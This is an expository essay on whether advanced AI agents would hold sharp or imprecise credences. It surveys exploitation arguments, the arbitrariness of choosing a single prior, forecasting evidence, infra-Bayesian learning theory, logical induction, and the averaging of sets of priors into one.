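The argument first needs to show that an agent violating any axiom of expected utility theory will accept a guaranteed loss, and nobody has shown this for the continuity axiom. Continuity requires, roughly, that an agent will accept a small enough risk of a terrible outcome for the chance to improve on what it has. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to remove even a tiny chance of the terrible outcome. That may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk in return for the penny, so it has not accepted a guaranteed loss.

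This gap does little to help defenders of imprecise credences. An agent that follows maximality violates completeness, and Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds, at least for modelling AI behaviour. A maximin agent satisfies completeness but violates independence, for which Bales also accepts an exploitation argument. More importantly, the version of the theorem Bales discusses assumes sharp credences, because its agents have preferences over prospects that already carry exact probabilities. An argument for sharpness needs Savage's version or Anscombe and Aumann's, which derive the probabilities from preferences.

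Bales's second objection is that advanced AI may remain exploitable. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. On a board of three, for example, Alice and Bob might prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol might prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice might prefer Z to X. Boards presumably keep voting because the problem rarely does them much harm or because voting has other benefits. An exploitable preference does harm only if someone can find it and has the means and the desire to use it, or if events trigger it. An agent that satisfies the axioms can also still lose to fraud, threats or better-informed traders.

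Full consistency also has drawbacks. Effort spent on it could go into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets. Computing the best choice across detailed descriptions of the world is intractable, although approximations may be feasible. A system that builds a consistent successor may also dislike the result. If the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor with consistent preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. The successor might then pay to get A instead of C, even though its maker prefers C. Bales judges that the drawbacks of complete immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits. For imprecise agents, the balance depends on how wide the credal set is and how often offers like A and B arrive one at a time.

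The third objection is that the conclusion would be uninformative even if it were true. An agent that pays a penny each time to trade an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple seems to have circular preferences, but it fits expected utility theory if it wants different foods at different times. Similarly, an agent that refuses both A and B could have a sharp credence and enjoy refusing bets. The theory rules out behaviour only after someone specifies what the agent values and, as Bales notes, also restricts what probabilities it can have.

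Bales thinks a weaker claim survives, namely that optimisation will push advanced AI toward approximating agents that cannot be exploited, especially in situations it is likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. An AI could fit this description by learning to check whether a series of offers contains a sure gain, while still having a wide credal set and no fixed price for most bets. Showing that it would have a single prior requires a further argument.

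### Where the later disputes bear on the argument

Premise 1, that imprecise agents forgo sure gains, depends on whether an agent can keep its credal set and still avoid dominated plans. The maximin agent in Elga's errata does both when offered bets A and B, but this may be harder with other sequences of bets.

Premises 2 (detection) and 3 (correction) are at issue in the disputes over whether an imprecise agent would rewrite itself, whether competitors would drive it out of a market, and whether training on forecasts would change it.

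Premise 4, that correction ends in one prior, raises the question of whether an agent can average a set of priors into one without losing anything it needs. Two cases cast doubt on the premise. A learner too small to model its whole world may do better with a set of models than with one, and a group of Bayesians who disagree may have joint preferences that don't fit any single prior.

All four premises are about choice, so whether thin evidence calls for imprecise belief is a separate question. Accumulating evidence might make credences sharp without any pressure from exploitation, which would support the conclusion even if the premises fail. Measurements of trained AI systems test the conclusion directly.

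## The case that imprecise credences answer to the evidence

Unlike the argument from missed gains, which concerns how an agent chooses, the main argument for imprecise credences concerns what evidence supports. Its defenders hold that some evidence does not favour any single number, so even a reasoner with more computing power would not find one.

Elga sets out this view before rejecting it. If a biased coin has landed heads in 83 per cent of thousands of tosses, your credence in heads on the next toss should be very close to 0.83. You have very little evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but your credence should clearly be near one half. The stranger's bag of toothpaste and jellyfish is harder, because you have no relevant statistics and the situation has no obvious symmetry. Better computers or a brain upgrade would not seem to help, since your only evidence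 would still be three odd objects.

The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". On Joyce's account, the credal set contains every probability function that the evidence does not exclude. Carr discusses Joyce's example of a coin from a factory that makes coins of every possible bias. If you spread your credence evenly over the biases, every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, is equally probable. Your credence in fewer than 17 heads is then 17/101, which is 1/606 more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. You would therefore have to prefer a $100 bet on fewer than 17 heads to a $100 bet on rolling a one, and Joyce doubts that anyone knows enough about the coin to justify this preference. Carr thinks that doubt about whether 17/101 is the right credence is enough to explain our reluctance to prefer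 the coin bet.

*Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a statistics review, raises a similar worry about dice: someone who knows nothing about a die should not make the same assessments as someone who is sure it is fair. Sharp credences can capture part of this difference. Take a coin instead of a die. If you spread your credence evenly over the coin's possible biases, seeing one head raises your credence in another from 1/2 to 2/3. If you are certain the coin is fair, your credence stays at 1/2. But before the first toss, you would accept the same bets on that toss in either case.

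### Why choosing one number can be arbitrary

DiGiovanni (2025) develops the argument in *Should you go with your best guess?*, drawing on earlier work with Jesse Clifton, a fellow AI safety researcher. DiGiovanni defines credences as the weights we give to possibilities according to how plausible we find them, and then use to make decisions. The argument is therefore about internal beliefs, not the odds at which we would bet or a probability function that an observer could use to rationalise our choices.

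DiGiovanni's main example is whether a pause in AI development would make an existential catastrophe less likely. A pause could give safety research and political institutions time to prepare. It could also favour reckless developers, who would be less likely to obey it. Someone who has thought hard about these considerations might say "less likely" if forced to guess, and still see no reason to prefer one exact way of weighing them.

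Principles such as fitting the evidence and preferring simpler hypotheses rule out some ways of weighing the considerations, but several remain, and they give different probabilities. Choosing one of those probabilities means favouring one weighing over the others without a reason. DiGiovanni concludes that a person should instead suspend judgment between the remaining weighings. He thinks that putting weights on the members of the credal set doesn't usually help, because the weights also have to be chosen without a reason.

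Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, objects that this confuses having no reliable procedure for finding the right credence with there being no right credence. One exact credence could still be the best supported, and if so, a more capable reasoner might find it.

Clifton, who wrote most of the appendix to DiGiovanni's essay, addresses this possibility by considering an ideal reasoner that can instantly work out the consequences of any prior but still has to choose one. One candidate principle is to treat possibilities equally when nothing favours one over another. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre long. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is at most half a metre is 1/2. If all face areas are equally likely, it is 1/4, and if all volumes are, it is 1/8. A reasoner might avoid this conflict by applying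 the principle only to whatever is most basic in explaining the world, such as the initial conditions of particles, but it is much less clear how to apply it to the possible laws of physics.

Another candidate is Solomonoff induction, which gives a hypothesis a higher prior probability if a shorter computer program can generate its predictions. But a program's length depends on the programming language. For any finite set of observations, someone can contrive a language in which "emeralds will turn blue tomorrow" gets a shorter program than "emeralds will stay green". One reader replied that the reasoner should choose the language before seeing any data. This prevents tailoring the language to the data, but many natural programming languages remain, and they produce different priors.

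Clifton finds it natural to imagine that superintelligent versions of ourselves would judge some theories simpler than others but find no answer in other cases. These examples show that familiar principles don't select one prior. An undiscovered principle might still do so, which leaves Chappell's possibility open, though Chappell doesn't offer one.

### Whether performance can settle the question

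If principles don't determine a single prior, perhaps we can choose one by its results. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) consider several things people might mean when they say a way of forming beliefs performs best.

They might mean that it avoids dominated plans. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that the relevant theorems only require an agent's choices to fit some prior. The theorems don't determine which prior, or show that the agent must believe it. They might instead mean that it performs well in the long run. Some learning methods provably approach the best available results, but only if the learner can keep trying strategies and observing what happens. An agent deciding how to prevent an irreversible catastrophe can't do this.

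A good track record is more useful, but we need some reason beyond the record itself to think that whatever produced the past successes will also operate in the new case. Finally, people sometimes reject a way of forming beliefs because it recommends actions that seem wrong, but this objection relies on intuition rather than measured performance.

Averaging an agent's results over many test problems doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the choice of how much weight to give each problem is itself a prior. For example, an agent with a credence of 0.3 in H expects to gain $7.50 by accepting Elga's bet A, while one with a credence of 0.7 expects to lose $2.50. Each thinks its own choice is better, and neither expectation shows whose credence is right.

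Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we have to rely partly on principles we accept for reasons other than performance. This also limits their own case, because they can't use performance to show that an agent should suspend judgment when its other principles give no further guidance. They present suspending judgment in such cases as a norm they favour.

### How much imprecision, and where the set ends

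Clifton (2026), in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly. The friend could defend the extra digits with the usual arguments for precision, such as that leaving them out discards information or exposes the friend to a money pump. Clifton reasons that anyone unmoved by these arguments here should not treat them as objections in principle to imprecise credences. The remaining question is how imprecise to be in each case.

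One reader replied that 0.5 is just as exact as 0.50496847, and that the longer number sounds silly because it suggests the friend's estimate is unusually stable. Another held that exact credences are an ideal that real reasoners should approximate. Clifton's example is therefore better evidence about what people find reasonable to say than about what they believe. Even if the example succeeds, it shows only that credences are slightly imprecise, which would rarely change a decision.

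Carr objects to wider sets by asking why the evidence from the stranger's bag should support a range of exactly 0.2 to 0.8 instead of 0.2 to 0.80001. A defender of ranges could say the evidence permits both, but a defender of sharp credences could equally say it permits several exact numbers. We could avoid choosing endpoints by using the whole range from 0 to 1 whenever the objective chances are unknown, but then we would have views about almost nothing.

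DiGiovanni replies that our beliefs are vague, and that the endpoints belong to the model, not the beliefs. A modeller has to put them somewhere, just as someone counting tall people has to choose a minimum height. A single credence also requires choosing between weighings that the evidence leaves open, and DiGiovanni considers this additional arbitrariness worse.

This is a reasonable answer about belief, but the endpoints still matter for decisions. A bet that pays only if H is false might be worth taking whenever the probability of H is below 0.75. Under maximality, an agent whose range stops at 0.7 must accept the bet, while one whose range stops at 0.8 may refuse. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, points out that people can't easily tell which set describes their uncertainty, and that decision rules for sets can be very sensitive to a single member of the set.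 Sharp credences are also hard to determine, but in Lewis's view a small change to them usually matters less.

### The record of precise forecasters

Lewis also argues that people who give exact numbers do well on questions that seem to call for imprecision. In December 2017, Lewis gave a 10 per cent probability that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019, despite knowing little about the politics of the 27 countries. None did, and the forecast earned a Brier score of 0.02, on a scale where zero is perfect and a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.5. Across all of Lewis's questions, Lewis averaged about 0.23 and the median forecaster about 0.32.

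Someone whose credences about the referendum ran from 0.05 to 0.6 could have refused an even-odds bet against it. Lewis thinks such a person would regularly pass up easy money. Evidence from a larger dataset also favours precision. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that coarsening them to match common verbal expressions of probability consistently made them less accurate. However, the coarsened forecasts were still single numbers, so the study does not test credal sets.

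DiGiovanni objects that an imprecise credence is not a number picked at random, so beating chance does not show that exact forecasts are better than imprecise ones, but is willing to grant that very wide credences would have lost information on these questions. The remaining dispute is over how far the result extends. Lewis argues that ordinary forecasting already goes well beyond available statistics. In early 2019, for example, a forecaster could look up staff turnover in the Trump White House, but had no formula for how much rumours about the chief of staff, Mick Mulvaney, should change the estimate.

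DiGiovanni thinks the distant future is different enough that we don't know how well forecasting skill carries over. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell toward chance about five years ahead. Decisions also combine many uncertain estimates, and modest imprecision in each can add up. If an outcome requires three independent steps, each with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, its probability may be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.22.

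The forecasting record is good evidence against wide credal sets on questions like those in the tournaments. A defender of imprecise credences can accept this and use the record to narrow those sets. The record is much weaker evidence for exact credences on questions whose answers nobody has been able to check.

### Whether maximality permits too much

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) considers a donor choosing between the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the nets save a young child's life for about $4,500, while an average wish costs about $7,500. If only the direct effects mattered, the nets would clearly be the better choice. But saving lives may raise or lower the future population, and a larger population may be good or bad in the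 long run. If the donor's credal set reflects this ignorance, some members favour one charity and others favour the other, so maximality permits either donation.

Mogensen finds maximality plausible because it doesn't impose a preference when the members rank the options differently. Lewis thinks it lets any single member block a preference, even when the donor finds that member much less plausible than the others. Also, when the choice is between accepting and refusing a bet, only the endpoints of the range matter under maximality. Ranges of 0.45 to 0.65 and 0.1 to 0.8 both make an even-odds bet on H optional, although they represent quite different states of belief.

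DiGiovanni answers that maximality gives sensible advice about ordinary goals. Under every plausible probability function, wandering blindly in the road is more likely to injure you than using the pavement. Maximality becomes so permissive only when someone tries to compare all of an action's effects on everyone, for all time. An agent can then choose between the remaining options on other grounds, such as a duty not to cause harm. DiGiovanni also thinks it would be motivated reasoning to sharpen our beliefs just to get the advice we want.

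Chappell thinks it reasonable to reject an argument that we can't compare actions like starting a nuclear war with their alternatives. We can be more confident that starting the war would be worse overall than that all the argument's premises are true. This is a serious challenge to very wide credal sets. But if the decision rule is at fault, the donor can replace that rule, maximality, and keep the imprecise beliefs.

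### An AI that examines its own beliefs

If this view is right, and an AI forms its beliefs by weighing reasons, greater capability should narrow its credal sets wherever it can find informative evidence. On questions where its principles allow several ways of weighing the reasons, more computation would not produce a single credence. The AI could still give a best guess if a user insisted, but it would not treat the guess as its belief. The view doesn't predict which of the permitted options the AI would choose.

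The argument is about what is rational, so it also leaves open whether a real AI would reason this way. Clifton and DiGiovanni don't assume that everyone must accept the same principles. An AI might care more about a simple theory than about avoiding arbitrary choices, and adopt a single prior for that reason. Training might also give an AI sharp credences that it never examines, or teach it to report exact numbers regardless of its evidence.

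DiGiovanni distinguishes this argument from the claim that agents need imprecise credences because their environment is more complex than they are. That claim could be true even if the evidence always supported an exact number, because a small agent might be unable to represent the hypothesis that yields that number.

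## The case that learners smaller than their world need sets of models

Some AI researchers argue that a learner too small to represent its true environment should use sets of probability distributions as its hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who work on the mathematics of AI alignment, have developed this idea into a theory called infra-Bayesianism.

### Why the true environment is not among the hypotheses

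A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each a probability distribution over everything it might observe, and gives each one a prior weight. The learning problem is realizable if the true environment is on the list with a positive weight. In that case, a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins guarantees that the learner's predictions eventually match the true probabilities of what it will observe. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to infra-Bayesianism, points out that this guarantee does not hold when the problem is non-realizable, meaning the true environment is missing from the list.

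A learner can use a hypothesis only if it can compute the hypothesis's predictions, so each hypothesis must take less computation than the learner itself. But a physical AI's environment includes the computer it runs on, so an exact model of that environment would have to contain an exact model of the AI, along with everything else. As Kosoy told AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, the agent is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space.

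Kosoy also argues from self-reference. If an agent could predict its own next action, it could do the opposite. Two agents that try to predict each other face a similar problem. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute devised "reflective oracles", a theoretical construct that lets agents include each other among their hypotheses. Kosoy considers this solution fragile because the agents must agree on the details in advance.

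One reader of the introduction objected that a learner can identify a process without being able to simulate it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns either the size of its largest fully connected group of points or the size of its largest group with no connections. Both are hard to compute for large networks. But the learner can tell which function it faces by asking for the value on a network of n points that are all connected, which is n for the first function and 1 for the second. Someone replying on the same page accepted the example but called such cases contrived. It is very unlikely that anyone could write down a list of hypotheses that is feasible to learn from and includes an exact description of the universe. Even in the example, a learner that had identified the function would still be unable to predict most of its values.

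### What can go wrong with a single prior

Suppose a learner has two models of a coin, one giving heads a chance of 0.4 on every toss and the other 0.6. The true chance is 0.5, and the learner starts with equal weight on the two models. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 model by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the log-odds rise or fall by about 0.405 with each toss. Since heads and tails are equally likely, the log-odds take a random walk, and after n tosses their typical distance from zero is about 0.405√n.

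A lead of eight heads or eight tails makes the learner more than 95 per cent certain of one model. The chance of a lead at least that large is about 48 per cent after 100 tosses, 94 per cent after 10,000 and over 99 per cent after a million. The learner starts with the correct forecast for the next toss, 0.5, but more data usually push its forecast close to 0.4 or 0.6. It may then pay almost 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, though the ticket is worth only 50 cents. It also never settles on one model for good, because the lead always switches sides again eventually.

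In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that, under fairly general conditions, a learner whose models are all wrong comes to concentrate its weight on whichever models are closest to the truth. The coin learner swings back and forth because its two models are equally close.

A longer list of models would solve this problem. If the learner spreads its credence evenly over every possible bias, its probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2), known as Laplace's rule. For a fair coin, this forecast converges to 0.5. But *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a sequence for which it never converges: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. None of the learner's models includes this simple pattern, so its forecast for heads keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. The forecast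 is highest at the end of a run of heads, just before a longer run of tails.

A further problem is that a Bayesian learner weighs each model by all its predictions, including those about things that don't matter to the learner. For example, suppose every even bit in a string is 1 and every odd bit is 0. Model A gives each even bit a 0.9 chance of being 1 and treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses. Model B gives each odd bit a 0.99 chance of being 0 and treats the even bits as fair coin tosses. A pair of bits has a probability of 0.45 under A and 0.495 under B, so each pair multiplies the odds in favour of B by 1.1. After 100 pairs, those odds are about 14,000 to 1. If the learner earns money only by predicting even bits, it has abandoned its useful model because that model predicts the odd bits poorly.

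### How infra-Bayesianism works

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a closed convex set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. For example, the hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 1 and the odd-numbered bits may be anything" is the set of all distributions that give probability 1 to every even-numbered bit being 1. This hypothesis can be true even if the odd-numbered bits follow a pattern that the learner could never compute.

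A single distribution can't leave the odd bits open in this way, because it assigns them definite probabilities, which the learner must be able to compute. This is why Kosoy told AXRP that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity.

Under any one hypothesis, the agent compares policies by maximin expected utility. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the post in which Appel and Kosoy presented the theory, calls whatever picks the worst case "Murphy". Suppose the agent can bet $1 at even odds on each bit or pass. Under the hypothesis about even bits, a bet on 1 at an even position always wins, but any bet at an odd position loses in the worst case. The best policy is therefore to bet on 1 at even positions and pass at odd ones, which guarantees $1 every two rounds.

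The agent usually has several hypotheses and can give each a prior weight. One hypothesis may concern the even bits, another the odd bits and a third the whole string. For each policy, the agent finds the worst-case value under each hypothesis and takes the weighted average of these values. It can therefore have sharp credences about which hypotheses to rely on without assigning probabilities to the distributions inside each one. It updates on evidence by a special rule that keeps its later choices consistent with its earlier plans.

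For the coin, putting the two original models into a set would not be enough, because every mixture of them still implies that heads will make up either 40 or 60 per cent of tosses in the long run. A better hypothesis is that the chance of heads on each toss is between 0.4 and 0.6 and may vary between tosses. This is true of the fair coin, so an agent that uses it never becomes confident of a false model. But an agent with only this hypothesis would refuse to pay 45 cents for a ticket worth 50 cents.

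That caution is more useful against an opponent. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a game with two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. Omega, a powerful predictor, chooses which one to ask. The player can decline or bet, and a bet wins $1.10 if the answer is correct and loses $1 if it is wrong. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his answer has no influence on the truth, expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But three quarters of the time, at least one of Bob's two planned answers is wrong, and Omega can ask him that question. Bob therefore loses an average of 47.5 cents per round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that includes every way Omega might choose the question, so she declines.

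The example shows how a natural-looking prior can fail against a better-informed opponent, but Bob has other ways to avoid losing. If Bob could answer by tossing a coin that Omega can't predict, the answer would be right half the time whichever question Omega chose, and the bet would be worth the expected 5 cents. A Bayesian with some prior weight on "Omega picks questions I will get wrong" would also learn to stop betting.

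### What an infra-Bayesian agent can learn

Learning theorists measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much more reward it could have earned if it had known the right hypothesis from the start. The simplest setting is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, with unknown rewards. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

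Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives each arm an unknown credal set in place of an unknown distribution. On each round, nature can pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. Let V be the highest worst-case expected reward that any arm offers. The regret after N rounds is then

N × V − (the lowest total reward the agent can expect, over all of nature's strategies).

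In one of Kosoy's examples, an algorithm sets the traffic lights in a small city. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights. A standard bandit model requires each light setting to have a fixed distribution of results. Models that allow an adversary usually require the reward to vary with the setting in some regular way. Kosoy's model requires only that the average total number of trips be fixed, and the algorithm can learn that average.

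Kosoy's algorithm keeps every hypothesis that fits the results so far, optimistically selects the one with the highest worst-case reward, and repeatedly plays that hypothesis's best arm. Either the arm yields at least that reward, or the results eventually rule the hypothesis out. Kosoy proves that regret over N rounds grows roughly as √N, so playing 100 times as many rounds reduces the average shortfall per round to about a tenth. If the gap between the hypotheses is clear enough, regret grows only logarithmically.

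These guarantees require the credal sets to be defined by equations, such as "the average number of trips equals this constant". For one family of sets defined by inequalities, Kosoy proves that regret grows at least as fast as N^((D − 3)/(D − 1)), where D is the number of dimensions. This is √N when D = 5 but N^0.95 when D = 41, so the agent hardly learns in the second case. Some natural partial hypotheses, such as "this arm pays at least 0.3 on average", can therefore be hard to learn.

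Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the theory to a much wider range of problems and give a general test for which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn at a reasonable rate. For problems with finitely many states and repeated episodes, their bound on regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, while the best earlier bound grew as the two-thirds power. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, the new bound is 1,000 and the earlier one is 10,000.

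More than one hypothesis can be true at once, because the sets can overlap. An agent with low regret on every hypothesis will earn, on average, at least about as much as the highest amount that any true hypothesis guarantees. A vague hypothesis therefore doesn't limit the agent's earnings if a more informative one is also true.

The standard is still modest, because it compares the agent with what it could have guaranteed, not with the best it could have done given how the environment actually behaved. Appel and Kosoy defend this choice by citing an earlier theorem that regret against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. More awkwardly, the argument for sets starts from limited computing power, but neither paper provides an efficient algorithm. Kosoy's analysis ignores how much computation is needed, and Appel and Kosoy acknowledge that their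 method for episodic problems is inefficient.

Sets of models can also help when a system's training data differ from the data it encounters later. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) infers a credal set from several training datasets and derives bounds on a model's errors, including when no available model is exactly right.

### Responses that keep single numbers

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements that a reasoner with limited computing power can't yet check. Each day the method gives every statement a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability. It simulates many traders and chooses prices so that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

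Suppose again that every even bit is 1. For each even bit, one possible trader buys a ticket that pays $1 if the bit is 1. If the price kept returning to 90 cents or less, this trader could gain at least 10 cents each time, and its total profit would grow without limit. Logical induction rules this out, so the price must approach $1, whatever the odd bits do. The trader acts as a partial hypothesis because it never has to bet on the odd bits, but the learner's credences are still all single numbers.

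Diffractor and Vanessa acknowledge that logical induction works in non-realizable problems. But its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the published algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Logical induction also produces forecasts, while infra-Bayesianism is mainly about how to act in an environment that responds to the agent.

Appel and Kosoy's method uses a similar market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, which profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds conflict with it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant whatever happens. A bettor with a true hypothesis can't profit indefinitely, since its wealth would eventually exceed the total, so the odds must come to agree with the hypothesis. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits when the odds overestimate rewards. For example, if a true hypothesis says that an arm yields at least 0.7,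 and the arm actually yields 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but too high.

The market's odds for each action form a single probability distribution, so this learner would give one number if asked for a probability, even though its hypotheses are sets. It randomises between actions to limit its regret against the hypotheses close to its forecast, rather than simply maximising expected reward under that distribution.

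Another response is tempered Bayesian updating, which weakens the effect of the evidence by raising each model's likelihood to a power below 1. With a fixed power of 0.1, the steps in the coin learner's log-odds shrink from 0.405 to about 0.04. This only delays the problem, since the log-odds wander just as far after 100 times as many tosses.

A power that falls as data accumulate works better. If the power after n tosses is 1/√n, the typical distance of the log-odds from zero stays at about 0.405. The forecast is then between 0.48 and 0.52 about two thirds of the time, so the learner will usually buy the 45-cent ticket that the set-based agent refuses. However, the learner learns more slowly when one of the models is right. If the true chance of heads is 0.6, ordinary updating typically reaches odds far above a billion to one after 1,000 tosses, while this version reaches about 13 to 1.

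Generalised Bayesian updating weighs models by their performance on whatever the learner cares about, instead of by the probability they give to all the data. If only the even bits count, each pair of bits in the earlier example favours model A by a factor of 1.8, and the learner keeps its useful model. But this method requires knowing in advance which predictions matter.

### Whether worst-case choice makes every option look catastrophic

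For any action, a broad credal set will usually contain some distribution under which that action leads to disaster. Critics of infra-Bayesianism object that the agent would then see every option as catastrophic and choose whichever was slightly less bad. The agent could avoid this by narrowing its sets, but doing so requires much of the knowledge the sets were supposed to make unnecessary.

Defenders reply that the agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis and then averages across hypotheses. Suppose it gives weight 0.99 to a set of ordinary worlds and 0.01 to a set in which a meteor strikes tomorrow. In the ordinary set, the worst-case value is 10 for saving money and 4 for spending it on a farewell party. In the meteor set, the values are −1,000 and −998. Saving scores −0.1 overall and the party scores −6.02, so the agent saves. The meteor lowers both scores but barely changes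 the difference between them. If all these worlds were in one set, the agent would compare only −1,000 with −998 and hold the party.

This is a good reply when the agent can separate its possibilities into hypotheses and has some basis for weighting them. The agent can also learn from experience that disasters are rare, if one of its hypotheses limits how often they happen. But the weights of 0.99 and 0.01 are sharp credences, so the agent avoids paralysis by being precise about the meteor. The objection still applies to questions where nothing supports one set of weights over another, which DiGiovanni believes is the case for many long-run effects.

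Worst-case choice can also look reckless. *Knightian uncertainty* describes two boxes, each with drawers A and B, and an agent that doesn't know which box it faces. In both boxes, drawer A has a 99 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of a large prize. Its expected value is $3 in one box and $5 in the other. Drawer B gives a certain $2 in the first box and $10 in the second. An agent using maximin expected utility picks drawer A, because its lowest expected value is $3 and drawer B's is $2, and almost certainly loses $1,000. The rule takes the worst case over boxes but still averages over the outcomes within a drawer. A sharp agent sure that it faced the first box would also pick drawer A, but one that thought the boxes equally likely would pick drawer B.

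### Whether limited computation requires sets

A learner with limited computation can use a set of models, but nobody has shown that it must. Logical induction is a counterexample for forecasting, because it learns partial patterns in a world it can't fully model and still has sharp credences. A small learner needs a way to keep what it knows about the even bits of a sequence without being penalised for its ignorance of the odd ones. A convex set of models can do this, and so can a trader that bets on only some questions.

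The case for sets is stronger when the learner has to act, because sets let it use a partial model to guarantee a certain level of reward. Simpler methods are sometimes enough, though. Kosoy notes that in repeated games with finitely many strategies, a standard algorithm without credal sets has regret of order √N. Sets offer more when there are infinitely many options and rewards vary irregularly between them, or when a clear gap between hypotheses allows much faster learning.

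The argument from size weakens the prediction that a capable agent will start with one prior and update it by Bayes' rule. An agent that noticed its forecasts swinging between 0.4 and 0.6 would have a reason to change its method. It might add models, temper its updates, run an internal market or adopt sets of models, but only the last would make its hypotheses imprecise.

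## The view that a set of priors can be averaged into one

A learner with two models of a coin can make a single forecast by taking a weighted average of them. Some writers think that any agent with a credal set can do the same. On their view, an apparently imprecise credence is uncertainty about which probability is right, and giving each candidate a weight yields a sharp credence. If so, an agent that wanted to stop missing sure gains would only need to choose weights.

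### Why a single bet depends only on the average

Suppose an agent has two models of a device that either succeeds or fails on each trial. One model gives success a chance of 0.2 on every trial, and the other gives it 0.8. Let H now be the proposition that the next trial succeeds. If the agent gives model i a weight of w_i, and the weights add up to 1, its credence in H is

P(H) = Σ w_i p_i(H).

With equal weights, this is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5.

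A bet that wins *a* dollars if H is true and loses *b* dollars otherwise has an expected value of *p*(*a* + *b*) − *b* when the probability of H is *p*. This value is linear in *p*, so averaging it over the models gives the same result as using the average probability. The agent therefore values every bet on this one trial as it would if it knew that the device succeeds half the time. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, makes the same point about a coin from a gambler's basement. Someone who has to bet on the next toss, with no idea which way the coin might be biased, can only bet as though it were fair.

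Kyburg (2013) argues in *Higher Order Probabilities* that an agent whose credence differed from the average would be committed to betting against itself. Suppose its credence in H is 0.45 but it weights the 0.2 and 0.8 models equally. It values a $1 ticket on "H is true and the 0.2 model is right" at 10 cents, and one on "H is true and the 0.8 model is right" at 40 cents. Together these tickets pay the same as a $1 ticket on H. A trader could sell the agent both for 50 cents, buy a ticket on H from it for 45, and keep 5 cents whatever happened. The argument assumes that someone can eventually find out which model is right, since otherwise nobody could settle the two tickets.

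Kyburg concludes that probabilities of probabilities add nothing conceptually. A single joint distribution over models and outcomes does the same work.

### What a sharp credence can still express

The average leaves out how easily evidence would change the agent's credence, but the joint distribution includes it. If the first trial succeeds, Bayes' rule changes the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.2 and 0.8. The credence in another success is then 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. An agent that knows the device succeeds half the time stays at 0.5. Philosophers call a credence resilient when new evidence changes it little.

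The difference affects choices even before the first trial. The uncertain agent gives two successes in a row a probability of 0.34, and the other agent gives them 0.25. The uncertain agent would also pay to watch a trial before deciding whether to buy a 50-cent ticket on the next one. Half the time it would see a success and buy a ticket worth 68 cents, gaining 18 cents, so watching is worth 9 cents on average. The other agent already knows the chance of success, so watching is worth nothing to it.

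Pearl describes a more extreme case, in which a defective machine produces 49 per cent double-headed coins, 49 per cent double-tailed coins and 2 per cent fair ones. Before the first toss of a coin from this machine, the probability of heads is 0.5. If the coin lands heads, the probability of heads on the next toss rises to 0.99. If that toss lands tails, the coin must be fair, so the probability returns to 0.5 and stays there whatever later tosses show.

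A set without weights handles the device less well. Each model gives the same chance of success on every trial, so the range is still 0.2 to 0.8 after a success. The linguist Daniel Lassiter uses this kind of failure to argue that hierarchical models, which put probabilities on probability functions, are better than plain sets.

### Carr's argument from vague endpoints

Carr reaches a related position from the objection that a credal set's exact endpoints are arbitrary. The natural response is to give some probabilities more weight than others, according to how compatible they are with the evidence. But an agent can already have credences about which probabilities its evidence supports, and these would serve the same purpose as the weights. Carr infers that the revised view is just a complicated description of sharp credences combined with uncertainty about what it is rational to believe.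 Carr allows that defenders might find some other account of the weights.

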